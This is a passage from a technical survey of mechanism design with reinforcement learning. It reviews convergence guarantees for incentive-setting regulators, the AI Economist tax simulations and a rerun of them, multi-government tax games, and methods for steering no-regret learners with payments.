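Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the best response at all. Their regulator searches over its own policy and the learner's policy together, and pays a penalty if the learner's policy isn't a best response:

$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\; W(\phi,\theta) - \lambda\,\big[J^*(\phi) - J(\phi,\theta)\big].$$

The bracket is the learner's shortfall, or how much more it could earn by switching to its best policy. A larger weight $\lambda$ forces the planned behaviour closer to what the learner would do.

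The data sharing game shows how this helps. When the tax is below 1/3, a learner that cooperates with probability $p$ falls short by $(1-3x)p$, so for two learners the regulator maximises

$$1 + \big(2-\lambda(1-3x)\big)(p+q).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the best plan at any tax below about 27% is for both learners to defect, which scores 1. Between 27% and 1/3, the best plan is for both to cooperate, and the score rises linearly from 1 to 5. The penalty has turned the step into a ramp that a gradient method can follow, but the ramp is only 7 percentage points wide, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it narrower. With $\lambda = 1$, the ramp extends down to a tax of zero, where the best plan scores 3 with both learners cooperating, although untaxed learners would defect.

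To keep the shortfall below a small amount, $\lambda$ has to grow in inverse proportion to that amount. The number of steps in Shen and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to $\lambda/\varepsilon$, again ignoring logarithms, so a plan with a smaller shortfall takes longer to compute.

The penalty approach also works when two learners compete directly. In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) add up what each player could gain by changing its own policy to measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. This sum, called the Nikaido-Isoda function, is zero only at an equilibrium. Their method, PANDA, first trains each player against the other's current policy to estimate these gains. It then moves the pair towards an equilibrium that suits the regulator before updating the incentives.

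Shen and colleagues had already applied a penalty of this kind to zero-sum games. Zheng and colleagues' guarantee covers the original problem, and they argue that the earlier guarantee covers only the penalised one. In their tests, $\lambda=1$ gave the designer a relatively high reward but left the players far from equilibrium, just as in the taxed game. Values of 4 and 10 brought the players close to equilibrium, though 10 slightly reduced the designer's reward.

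PANDA's proof relies on an entropy bonus, which gives a zero-sum game exactly one equilibrium. The proof also assumes that every player takes every action with at least some fixed minimum probability, which rules out learners with nearly deterministic policies, for which the PL condition fails.

### Learning values instead of following gradients

The leader can also learn a table of long-run values. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, analyse a game in which the leader acts first in each state and the follower sees that action before responding. Both players repeatedly update their estimates of what each pair of actions is worth. After $k$ updates, the largest error in the leader's table is at most

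$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}\gamma^k + \frac{3\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is the most that either player could lose if the other chose an unexpected action.

The first term shrinks quickly, but the second does not shrink, and it can be large enough to make the bound useless. In Jeong and Lee's one-state example, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.5, so the bound on the error never falls below 7.5, while the true values lie between 2.2 and 4.1. The errors shrank steadily in their simulations, so the algorithm worked much better than the theorem guarantees. The proof also assumes that no player is ever indifferent between actions, and Jeong and Lee note that without suitable conditions the updates can cycle forever.

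This kind of leader is also weaker than one that commits to a policy for the whole game. It chooses the best action afresh in each state, so it can't benefit from a threat it would prefer not to carry out, such as the retaliation in tit for tat.

The table compares the guarantees. Here $\varepsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient, and all the rates ignore logarithmic factors.

| Method | Who the learners are | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
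|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | One learner | Exact derivatives, one best policy, PL condition | $1/\varepsilon$ regulator updates |
| Thoma and colleagues | Separate learners with an entropy bonus | Learners end up near their best response | $1/\varepsilon^2$ regulator updates |
| Saxena and colleagues | One learner with an entropy bonus | Network can nearly represent the best policy | $1/\varepsilon$ regulator updates, $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
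| Shen and colleagues | One learner, or two in a zero-sum game | A reliable way to compute best responses | $\lambda/\varepsilon$ updates on the penalised problem |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two learners in a zero-sum game | Minimum action probabilities, PL condition on the penalised problem | $1/\varepsilon$ regulator updates, $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples |
| Jeong and Lee | One follower that sees each action | No ties | Fast convergence, up to a permanent error |

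### What a stationary point is worth

Convergence to a stationary point is not convergence to high welfare. Wei and colleagues show this with an example small enough to solve by hand. A leader earns 5 if one of two followers goes to the other's goal instead of its own, and 6 if both do. Follower 1 will switch for a payment of 1, and follower 2 for a payment of 2. There are four stationary points:

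| Payments to followers 1 and 2 | Who switches | Leader's earnings after payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Nobody | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Follower 1 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | Follower 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | Both | 3 |

The leader should pay only follower 1. But if it starts by offering each follower 0.5, neither switches, and the gradient leads it to cut both payments to zero because they gain it nothing. If it starts by offering 2 to follower 1 and 3 to follower 2, it cuts the payments to 1 and 2 and then stops. Cutting follower 2's payment any further would lose that follower and reduce the leader's earnings from 3 to about 2. Its earnings would reach 4 only once that payment fell to zero.

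These values also depend on optimistic tie-breaking. At a payment of exactly 1, follower 1 is indifferent. If it stayed with its own goal, the leader would get −1 instead of 4, because the formula subtracts the payment whichever goal the follower chooses.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm treats the followers' best responses as a constraint and searches over payments and follower policies together. Each step moves in a direction that improves the leader's objective, with a correction large enough to reduce the followers' shortfall. An extra payment for an action raises a follower's return in proportion to how often the follower takes that action, so the correction raises payments for actions that the planned policy takes more often than the follower's best response would.

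They tested the algorithm on two robots in a six-by-six grid. Each robot earned 10 at its preferred goal and 8 at two others, and the leader wanted both to finish at the less preferred ones. All three runs began with a payment of 2 for each robot and differed only in the robots' starting policies:

| Starting policies | Final payments | Leader's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' best response to the initial payments | 1.62, 1.82 | 0.07 |
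| Best for the leader | 3.23, 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to go where the leader wants, the other unlikely | 3.23, 0.51 | 1.75 |

All three runs converged, and the robots' combined shortfall was below 0.0003 in each. The algorithm succeeded in that sense, but the best result was more than 100 times the worst. A regulator planning on a computer can try many starting points and keep the best result, but one adjusting real incentives has to start from what people already do. In these runs, that starting point produced a result of 0.07.

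The convergence theorem behind these runs is also weaker than it looks. Even with the best step size, its bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations. More seriously, the proof requires a single PL constant for all policies, but the constant that Wei and colleagues construct depends on the policy. No single constant exists for the softmax policies the paper covers, as the learner that cooperates 0.2% of the time illustrates. An assumption like Zheng and colleagues' minimum action probability would probably repair the proof, but it would exclude settled learners.

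### When the learners affect one another

When learners affect one another, as taxpayers do, the regulator's inner problem is a game, and most of these guarantees don't cover it.

Because Wei and colleagues assume independent followers, they can replace the followers' separate problems with the single problem of maximising the sum of their returns. This would give the wrong answer in the data sharing game, where the sum of the two payoffs is highest when both learners cooperate, even without a tax. The algorithm would therefore set no tax, and both learners would defect.

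Thoma and colleagues' theory allows many learners with different preferences, but the learners don't interact either. In their tax experiment, two groups of households chose how much to work and which of three goods to buy, while the regulator set an income tax and a sales tax on each good. Their method raised social welfare by about 25%. But wages and prices were fixed, so one household's decisions never changed what another could earn or buy. Thoma and colleagues leave games between learners to future work.

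Interaction matters because a game can have several equilibria, and an entropy bonus doesn't always remove them. With a 25% tax, a bonus of 1 for mutual cooperation and an entropy weight of 0.05, the data sharing game has three equilibria, at cooperation rates of about 0.8%, 17% and nearly 100%. Learners drift away from the middle one, so they end up with welfare of either 1.03 or almost 5, depending on where they start.

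The hypergradient still exists here, but it describes only the equilibrium that the learners currently occupy. The regulator puts all the learners' zero-gradient conditions together and differentiates them as one system. For two identical learners and a bonus of $I$, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{3p(1-p)}{t - I\,p(1-p)}.$$

If the learners start at the low equilibrium, raising the tax from 25% to 27% adds almost 4 to welfare, because that equilibrium disappears at about 26.8% and the learners move to nearly full cooperation. At the low equilibrium, the formula predicts a gain of only about 0.04. The formula doesn't show this jump until the tax is very close to 26.8%, where the denominator reaches zero and the slope becomes infinite. Once the learners cooperate, they keep doing so until the tax falls below about 7%.

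Convergence proofs rely on assumptions that rule out such tipping points. PARL assumes that the Hessian's eigenvalues stay away from zero, which keeps the best response from changing abruptly. Zheng and colleagues study zero-sum games, where the entropy bonus leaves only one equilibrium, and they list broader multi-agent games as future work. They note that MetaGrad, which trains regulators for interacting learners, has no convergence guarantee.

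The closest result for a regulator of taxpayers is the local convergence result by Fiez and colleagues, which they extend to several followers under additional assumptions. It gives good reason to expect that a regulator that starts near a stable equilibrium will finish near it. But there may be a much better equilibrium elsewhere, like the one this regulator would miss by keeping its tax at 25%.

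## A tax planner trained together with its taxpayers: the AI Economist

Most convergence proofs don't cover taxpayers who trade with one another, but researchers had trained a tax regulator for such an economy well before most of those proofs appeared. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained the regulator and its taxpayers at the same time in a small simulated economy. Their expanded version in *Science Advances* (2022) added larger economies and a stronger comparison, and a 2021 preprint of that version lists the detailed settings.

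The 2020 paper uses the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" but notes that they don't imply nested training. The system trains the planner and the taxpayers jointly, the approach that succeeded in only one of eight runs of Escape Room.

### A small economy with a market

In the game, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten learners walk around a grid and collect wood and stone. A learner can spend one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. It can also buy and sell materials on an open market for up to 10 coins per unit. Skills differ between learners and never change.

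Everything a learner does costs labour. Building costs 2.1 units, a move or a pickup 0.21, and a market order 0.05. If $C$ is the learner's coins so far and $L$ its total labour, its utility is

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta = 0.23.$$

Each extra coin is worth less to a learner than the one before, so at some point work stops being worthwhile. Counting only the labour of building, a learner who earns 10 coins per house reaches that point at about 885 coins. If a 50% tax applies and the learner, as one of four, gets back a quarter of what it pays, it keeps 6.25 coins per house and reaches that point at about 115 coins. Taxes can thus reduce work sharply in this economy.

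The learners also divide up the work without being told to. Those with low building skill gather and sell materials, and those with high skill buy materials and build.

### What the regulator sees and decides

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the regulator sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, with boundaries near 10, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income within its bracket. Each rate is a multiple of 5%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the learners.

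The regulator observes everyone's coins and materials, the market, and the previous year's incomes, but not anyone's skill. A learner observes the squares around it, its own belongings and skill, the market, and the current tax rates. All the learners share one neural network but behave differently because they observe different things.

Zheng and colleagues gave the regulator one of two goals. One was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The other, which they call utilitarian, was an average of the learners' utilities that gives poorer learners more weight.

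The regulator and the learners both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy. The learners make 40 updates per batch, while the regulator makes only four, at a third of the learning rate, so its policy changes more slowly even though both train at the same time. The regulator also has less data to learn from, because a batch covers 6,000 steps but only about 60 tax decisions.

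Joint training is easier here than in the data sharing game, where a tax affects welfare only after the learners have updated. In Gather-Trade-Build, redistribution raises equality immediately, and equality counts towards welfare. The learners also observe the tax rates, so a learner that has trained under both high and low taxes can work less in a high-tax year and more in a low-tax year without further learning. The regulator then observes a tax's effect on production before the episode ends.

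### Phasing in labour costs and taxes

For this to work, the learners must first practise under many different taxes and know how to earn income, so Zheng and colleagues introduced the difficulties one at a time.

The learners first trained for 50 million steps without taxes (25 million, according to the preprint's table of settings). During this phase, the simulation gradually raised the penalty for labour to its full level. If the full penalty applied from the start, a beginner would be penalised for every move but rarely complete a house, and it could learn to do nothing.

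A second phase of a billion steps added taxes. A cap on the marginal rates rose from 10% to 100% over the first 27 million steps, while a large entropy bonus kept the regulator's choices close to random. The bonus shrank over 50 million steps, and at about 30 million the regulator began to improve its taxes. Welfare fell while the taxes were random, as expected, since rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100% average 50%. Welfare then climbed, with large swings, above the level reached under the standard tax schedules.

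When the researchers reduced the randomness in the taxes too quickly, the regulator failed to improve. They give no figures, but they plausibly explain that learners who perform poorly distort the regulator's reward. For example, learners who haven't yet discovered how to make money produce little at any tax rate, so a very high tax looks harmless, but it removes their reason to discover how. Random taxes help because in some years they are low enough for work to pay.

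*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) interprets the tax-free and random-tax stages as pretraining a procedure that returns the learners' best response to any tax. Under this interpretation, the AI Economist's taxpayers resemble Gerstgrasser and Parkes's later contextual follower, except that they keep changing while the regulator learns.

### A check against a known answer

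In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at each income $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

$G(z)$ is the average weight that the welfare function gives to people earning more than $z$, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. $a(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution and is larger when few people earn much more than $z$. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share of it that people keep rises by 1%. The formula gives a lower tax rate when people respond more strongly to taxes. If $G$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 2, the rate is 50% for an elasticity of 0.4, 31% for 0.87 and 12% for 3.

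Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy that fits Saez's assumptions. Each of 100 learners chooses once how many hours to work at its own hourly wage, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's pay. Utility is income minus $0.0005\,l^{3.5}$, where $l$ is hours worked, so everyone's elasticity is $1/(3.5-1) = 0.4$. Over five runs, the learned tax rates closely matched Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This shows that joint training can find a known optimum in an economy without trade where each learner makes only one decision.

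### Gains over the Saez tax

No formula gives the best tax for Gather-Trade-Build, so the researchers could only compare the planner's schedule with others: no tax, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and Saez's formula applied to the incomes that the learners reported.

With four learners on an open map, the AI Economist improved on the Saez tax by more than 8% in utilitarian welfare and more than 12% in equality times productivity. With ten learners, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The researchers ran each of these economies ten times. They also ran five trials on each of four ten-learner layouts where water cut some learners off from the wood. The AI Economist had the highest welfare in every layout, and all its leads were statistically significant except one over the US schedule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the 8% and 12% figures with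 the word "reportedly".

In the 2020 paper, the planner's lead over the Saez tax was larger, at 16% in equality times productivity. That Saez tax used an elasticity estimated from the learners' incomes, while the later Saez tax used whichever elasticity produced the highest welfare. The stronger baseline probably explains part of the drop from 16% to 12%, but the researchers also changed the training, so it's hard to say how much.

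The four-learner schedule looks odd because its highest rates fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues say they can't explain schedules like this intuitively, but they can describe some of the effects. The least skilled learners earned 9% more from trading than under the other taxes, and the most skilled learner transferred 46% more to the rest. In the 2020 version, the best builder bought more materials from the others under the learned tax than under the Saez tax, where it gathered more of its own. These purchases spread income through the market, in addition to the redistribution from the tax.

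Separate runs in the same economy produced similar tax schedules. The median distance between two learned schedules was 0.15 within one setting and 0.57 across settings, or about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket if the difference is spread evenly over the seven brackets. So the odd shape isn't an accident of one run. It could still be a mediocre stationary point that all the runs reach because they go through the same stages of training.

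### Shifting income between years

High earners learned to pay less tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins and 20% on anything above. A learner that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each year, 160 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 80 + 32 = 112. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming to distinguish it from evasion, which is impossible in the game because learners can't hide income.

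Taxpayers gain from gaming when tax rates fall at higher incomes, as they do under the Saez tax here and in parts of the learned schedule. The researchers saw no gaming under the US schedule, where rates only rise. The AI Economist lost revenue to gaming but still collected the most overall. A one-year model such as Saez's can't represent gaming.

The Saez formula also assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect other people's incomes. In the four-learner economy, only the best builder earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, yet a higher rate there lowers the incomes of the two least skilled learners, because the builder buys fewer materials and prices fall.

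This makes it hard to know which elasticity to put into the formula. The researchers trained learners under a range of flat taxes and estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from total income. At that value, a 50% tax cuts income by 45%. They also tried many values in the formula and trained learners under each resulting tax, with three runs per value. Welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. They attribute much of the gap between the two elasticities to interactions between learners.

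Another possible reason is that shortages of time and materials in the game limit how much more a learner can earn when taxes fall, which weakens the measured response. Under the utility function, a learner who received no transfers and could work without limit at constant pay would have an elasticity of $1/\eta - 1$, or about 3.3. The tuned value of 3 is just a setting that makes the formula perform well, and its closeness to 3.3 may be a coincidence. Whatever the reason, an economist who trusted the standard estimate would have set taxes too high.

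### A rerun in which joint training lost

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the AI Economist from the 2020 paper to compare it with MetaGrad, their method of differentiating through the learners' updates. They tested both against the US federal tax schedule in Gather-Trade-Build. The goal was to maximize equality multiplied by productivity.

When learners started from scratch under full taxes, MetaGrad beat both the US schedule and joint training. It taxed the lowest bracket heavily and the next one lightly, and the highest earners paid rates no higher than most others. Incomes were less equal than under the US schedule, but the learners traded and built more, and even the less skilled ended up with more money.

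The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tax-free first phase and a gradually rising cap, as Zheng and colleagues had done. Joint training briefly reached high welfare around episode 25,000 but finished no better than the US schedule. It taxed the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled learner stopped gathering. MetaGrad beat joint training again and also beat the US schedule in three of four runs. In the fourth, its welfare dropped abruptly around episode 150,000.

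This contradicts the original result on its face, but the two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Zheng and colleagues, four learners | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 25 × 25 | 15 × 15 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 100 |
| Steps per tax year | 100 | 10 |
| Training with taxes | 1 billion steps | 200,000 episodes (20 million steps) |
| Time for the cap to reach 100% | 27 million steps | 8,000 episodes (0.8 million steps) |
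| Regulator's entropy bonus | Starts high, then shrinks | One fixed weight |
| Welfare that counts | At the end of the episode | Added up over every step |
| Runs | 10 | 4 |

A learner with ten steps per tax year has little time to respond to a new tax. The whole rerun was also shorter than the 30 million steps for which the original regulator stayed nearly random. The gap is smaller when counted in tax years, 2 million against 10 million, but the learners in the rerun still had much less practice under random taxes, which Zheng and colleagues considered essential.

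The way Yang and colleagues chose their settings may also have affected the results. For every method, they trained 128 combinations of settings for 500 episodes each, dropped the worse half and repeated this with the rest. Only one combination was left after about 3,500 episodes, less than 2% of the full training. This procedure favours settings that do well early, and early success is a poor guide to later success in this game.

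MetaGrad's training shows why. Its welfare peaked early, at about episode 1,300, when high taxes had evened out incomes but production had not yet collapsed. Suppose the learners produce 200 coins and the equality measure is 0.5, so welfare is 100. Complete redistribution immediately doubles welfare to 200. If production then falls by three quarters, welfare drops to 50, half its level before the tax. From episode 25,000 to 100,000, production recovered while equality stayed roughly constant, and the tax came to resemble the progressive US schedule, with much lower rates on income between 39 and 84 coins.

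The learners in that run had come straight from an economy without taxes, so they needed time to learn that extra work was no longer worthwhile. Learners with long experience of random taxes would probably have worked less within the same episode, and the regulator would have learned sooner that its taxes reduced work. Neither paper tests this directly.

The rerun shows that joint training can fail in a smaller version of the same game, even with part of the AI Economist's preparation, and that the schedule for phasing in taxes may need new tuning for each economy. It doesn't refute the AI Economist, because it left out or shortened much of that preparation. Yang and colleagues also criticize the need to tune extra settings. Their comparison leaves out the Saez tax, so it doesn't test the 8% and 12% gains.

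### Whether the tax has to react to the economy

The AI Economist's regulator is a neural network that can set different taxes every year depending on what it observes. To test whether it needs these observations, Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced them all with a constant in Gather-Trade-Build and trained the regulator again. Over three runs, this made no difference to its performance. In Escape Room, MetaGrad also did as well without its observations as with them, over ten runs.

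They conclude that the best tax rates in this game can be constant. They had only three runs, so they could have missed a small benefit from observing the economy. They also kept the original network design, which includes a memory, so the regulator could still have counted the years and varied its rates on a timetable. But observing the details of who owns what evidently helps it little.

If a fixed schedule is good enough, the outer loop only has to choose seven numbers, and much simpler methods might do. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried some in three other environments, Harvest, Clean Up and a version of Escape Room. An ε-greedy bandit, which usually repeats the incentives that have worked best so far and occasionally tries others at random, matched or beat the AI Economist in two of them. Three kinds of bandit beat MetaGrad in all three environments. In these tests, the learners trained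 for a fixed number of episodes under each set of incentives before the regulator received its score. Zheng and colleagues designed their method for joint training, not for a nested loop like this. The tests also didn't include a bandit in Gather-Trade-Build, which has 1.8 billion possible schedules, far too many to try one by one.

Gasztowtt and colleagues then replaced the regulator with a language model. The model's weights stay fixed, and it proposes each new incentive from a prompt that describes the problem and lists earlier incentives and their results. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, found good incentives in fewer scored trials than the AI Economist, MetaGrad or the bandits. These counts exclude the episodes in which the learners adapted, which can account for most of the computation. *TaxAgent* (2025) similarly uses a language model to adjust tax rates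 based on household data and the latest figures for productivity and equality.

### Larger economies and competing governments

Other researchers changed the inner loop to make the economy more realistic. *TaxAI* (2023) replaces the grid with a Bewley-Aiyagari model, standard in macroeconomics, in which households with uncertain earnings save for bad years. The simulator takes its parameters from real data and handles up to 10,000 learners, compared with ten in Gather-Trade-Build. Households decide how much to work and save. The regulator sets public spending and taxes on income, wealth and consumption, and it sees totals and averages instead of each household's belongings. The paper also uses TaxAI as a benchmark to compare two methods from economics with seven multi-agent learning algorithms.

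*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income to TaxAI. The regulator learns the size of the payment together with the taxes, which makes it possible to compare economies with and without the payment. Two newer simulators, *EconGym* (2025) and *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), are meant to cover a wider range of economic tasks and to run fast. Speed could matter a great deal for the outer loop, because a fast simulator makes it practical to let the learners adapt fully before each policy change.

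Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, change the outer loop itself by adding more governments. Each one taxes its own households, but capital can move between them. A government with capital $K$ and capital tax rate $\tau$ gains or loses

$$-\phi\,(\tau - \bar\tau)\,K$$

in each period, where $\bar\tau$ is the average rate across governments and $\phi$ here measures how easily capital moves. If $\phi$ is 0.5, a government that taxes capital 10 percentage points above the average loses 5% of its capital per period.

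The training method uses ideas from both approaches to timing. A government keeps its policy for several steps while the households act at every step, and the households' networks take that policy as an input. The simulation also starts with little competition and raises $\phi$ gradually, much as the AI Economist phased in its taxes. Compared with independent PPO, in which each agent trains separately, the method with two governments lowered the Gini coefficients of income and wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 5.0% and 4.9%, and raised average output by 4.1%.

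With several governments, better training doesn't necessarily raise overall welfare. Each government has a reason to undercut the others' capital taxes, even if all would be better off with higher ones. The regulators can then face a social dilemma of their own, with no higher authority to change their payoffs.

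## Learners that never settle, or that anticipate the regulator

High earners in the AI Economist learned to exploit a fixed tax schedule by shifting income between years, but they never tried to change the schedule. A shrewder taxpayer might work less this year to get the regulator to cut taxes next year. Other learners may never stop changing their behavior, so a regulator that waited for them to adapt fully would wait forever. Both cases violate the assumption behind the nested loops, that learners settle on a best response to the current rule.

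### Learning without regret

A weaker assumption is that learners have no regret. A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, with everyone else's behavior unchanged:

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t).$$

Here $a_i^t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, $a_{-i}^t$ are the others' actions, and $u_i$ is the learner's payoff, including any payments from the regulator. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret, $R_i(T)/T$, shrink to zero whatever the others do. A well-known example is exponential weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total past payoff. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.017 per round.

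Learners can have low regret even if their play never settles. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) includes the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. Only the long-run frequencies converge. A regulator facing such learners should therefore score a policy by average welfare over many rounds, not by welfare at the end of training.

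### Exploiting a long memory

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a leader can always earn close to its Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner. The leader repeats its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other action then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner mostly stops choosing it.

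Some learners let the leader earn more. Deng and colleagues study *mean-based* learners, which nearly always play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Exponential weights is one of these. Their example is a game with the following payoffs (the leader's comes first), where 0.1 stands in for a small number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
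| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner compares what each action would have earned in total:

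| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

From round 550 onward, Middle would earn the learner 1 per round. But Middle's payoffs were so low in the first half that its total stays below Right's until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, and the leader earns 900, or 0.9 per round averaged over the whole game.

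The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned it more, so it has no regret. It did badly only by the stricter standard of *swap regret*, which compares each action the learner played with the alternatives over the rounds in which it played that action. Playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 450.

Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where such a learner plays a given action, that action must be close to its best response to the leader's average behavior in those rounds. The leader could have committed to that average behavior and earned about the same, so it gained nothing by changing its strategy over time. The result also covers any no-regret learner with only two actions, such as cooperating and defecting, because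 with two actions having no regret implies having no swap regret.

The protection is weaker in the settings that matter most to a regulator. Hartline notes that games with several steps or private information need stronger conditions than no swap regret. The leader's guarantee can also fail when the leader faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value.

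A long memory can also make learners hard to learn from. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a leader facing a mean-based learner needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to find its Stackelberg strategy, but only a polynomial number if the learner has no swap regret. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites a proof that planning the best long-run strategy is NP-hard in general, even for a leader that knows the learner's payoffs.

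### Steering learners with shrinking payments

A regulator can also use the no-regret property to help the learners. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a regulator that wants to move players from a bad equilibrium to a better one. The regulator knows the game and an upper limit on the players' regret, and has chosen a target equilibrium in which no player randomises. It can pay players but not fine them. It succeeds if average play converges to the target while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

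One example is the stag hunt in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024). The payoffs, divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, are 1 each if both players hunt and 0.4 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer 0.8. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both gathering. Learners who start out mostly gathering will keep gathering.

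Zhang and colleagues' payment rule gives a player nothing for gathering. A player who hunts receives a small bonus $\alpha$ if the other also hunts, and $1+\alpha$ if the other gathers. One player's payoffs become:

| | Other hunts | Other gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ |
| **Gather** | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Hunting is now better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the other player does. The large payment compensates a player for hunting alone, so the regulator rarely has to pay it once both players hunt.

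The bound on the payments follows from the definition of regret. Each round of gathering adds at least $\alpha$ to a player's regret, so a player whose regret is at most $R$ gathers in at most a fraction $R/(\alpha T)$ of the rounds. The average payment to the other player is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{R}{\alpha T}.$$

A larger bonus $\alpha$ makes players switch sooner but costs more after they switch. The best balance is $\alpha = \sqrt{R/T}$. If the regret $R$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for standard algorithms, both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

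Suppose $R = \sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, a bonus of about 0.032 limits gathering to less than 3.2% of rounds and the average payment to less than 0.064. Over 100 million rounds, these limits fall to 1% and 0.02, but the limit on *total* payments per player rises from about 63,000 to 2 million.

No fixed total budget is enough to keep every group of no-regret players out of a bad equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe players who keep returning to the bad equilibrium unless the current payments make it unstable. Each time the regulator makes it unstable, the players can respond in a way that forces the regulator to pay at least half a unit. With a budget of $B$, the regulator can therefore do this at most $2B$ times, after which the players stay at the bad equilibrium.

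Shrinking payments can help players coordinate on a target, but the target also has to be an equilibrium without them. In the untaxed data sharing game, a player always gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the regulator would have to pay each player at least 1 per round forever to sustain cooperation.

Games with several steps are harder to steer if the regulator sees only the moves that players actually make. It may need to reward a choice in a situation that rarely arises, and the rarer the situation, the larger the reward has to be. Zhang and colleagues proved that no constant cap on individual payments works in all such games. If the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, steering is possible, but the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in a one-step game.

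### When the regulator doesn't know the players

A regulator may not know what the players want. It can't reliably find out by raising the payment for an action until a player switches to it, because a no-regret learner remembers old payments and may switch long after the new one would justify it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the regulator choose payments that make the learner's total reward as low as possible, while the learner tries to raise it. This drives the average payments to the level where the learner is indifferent between its actions. If the regulator ends up paying 0.3 more on average for B than for A, the learner must value A 0.3 more than B.

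The regulator can then use what it has learned to steer the other learners. Its average result, after subtracting payments, falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. This version also allows permanent payments when they are worth their cost, so it could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several steps, where the regulator sees only how each round turned out. The method simultaneously learns the players' preferences, computes a good equilibrium and steers the players towards it. The distance from the target shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the proof assumes that players learn separately under each signal the regulator sends and start afresh when they see a new one.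 Software can do that, but people would probably carry over what they had learned.

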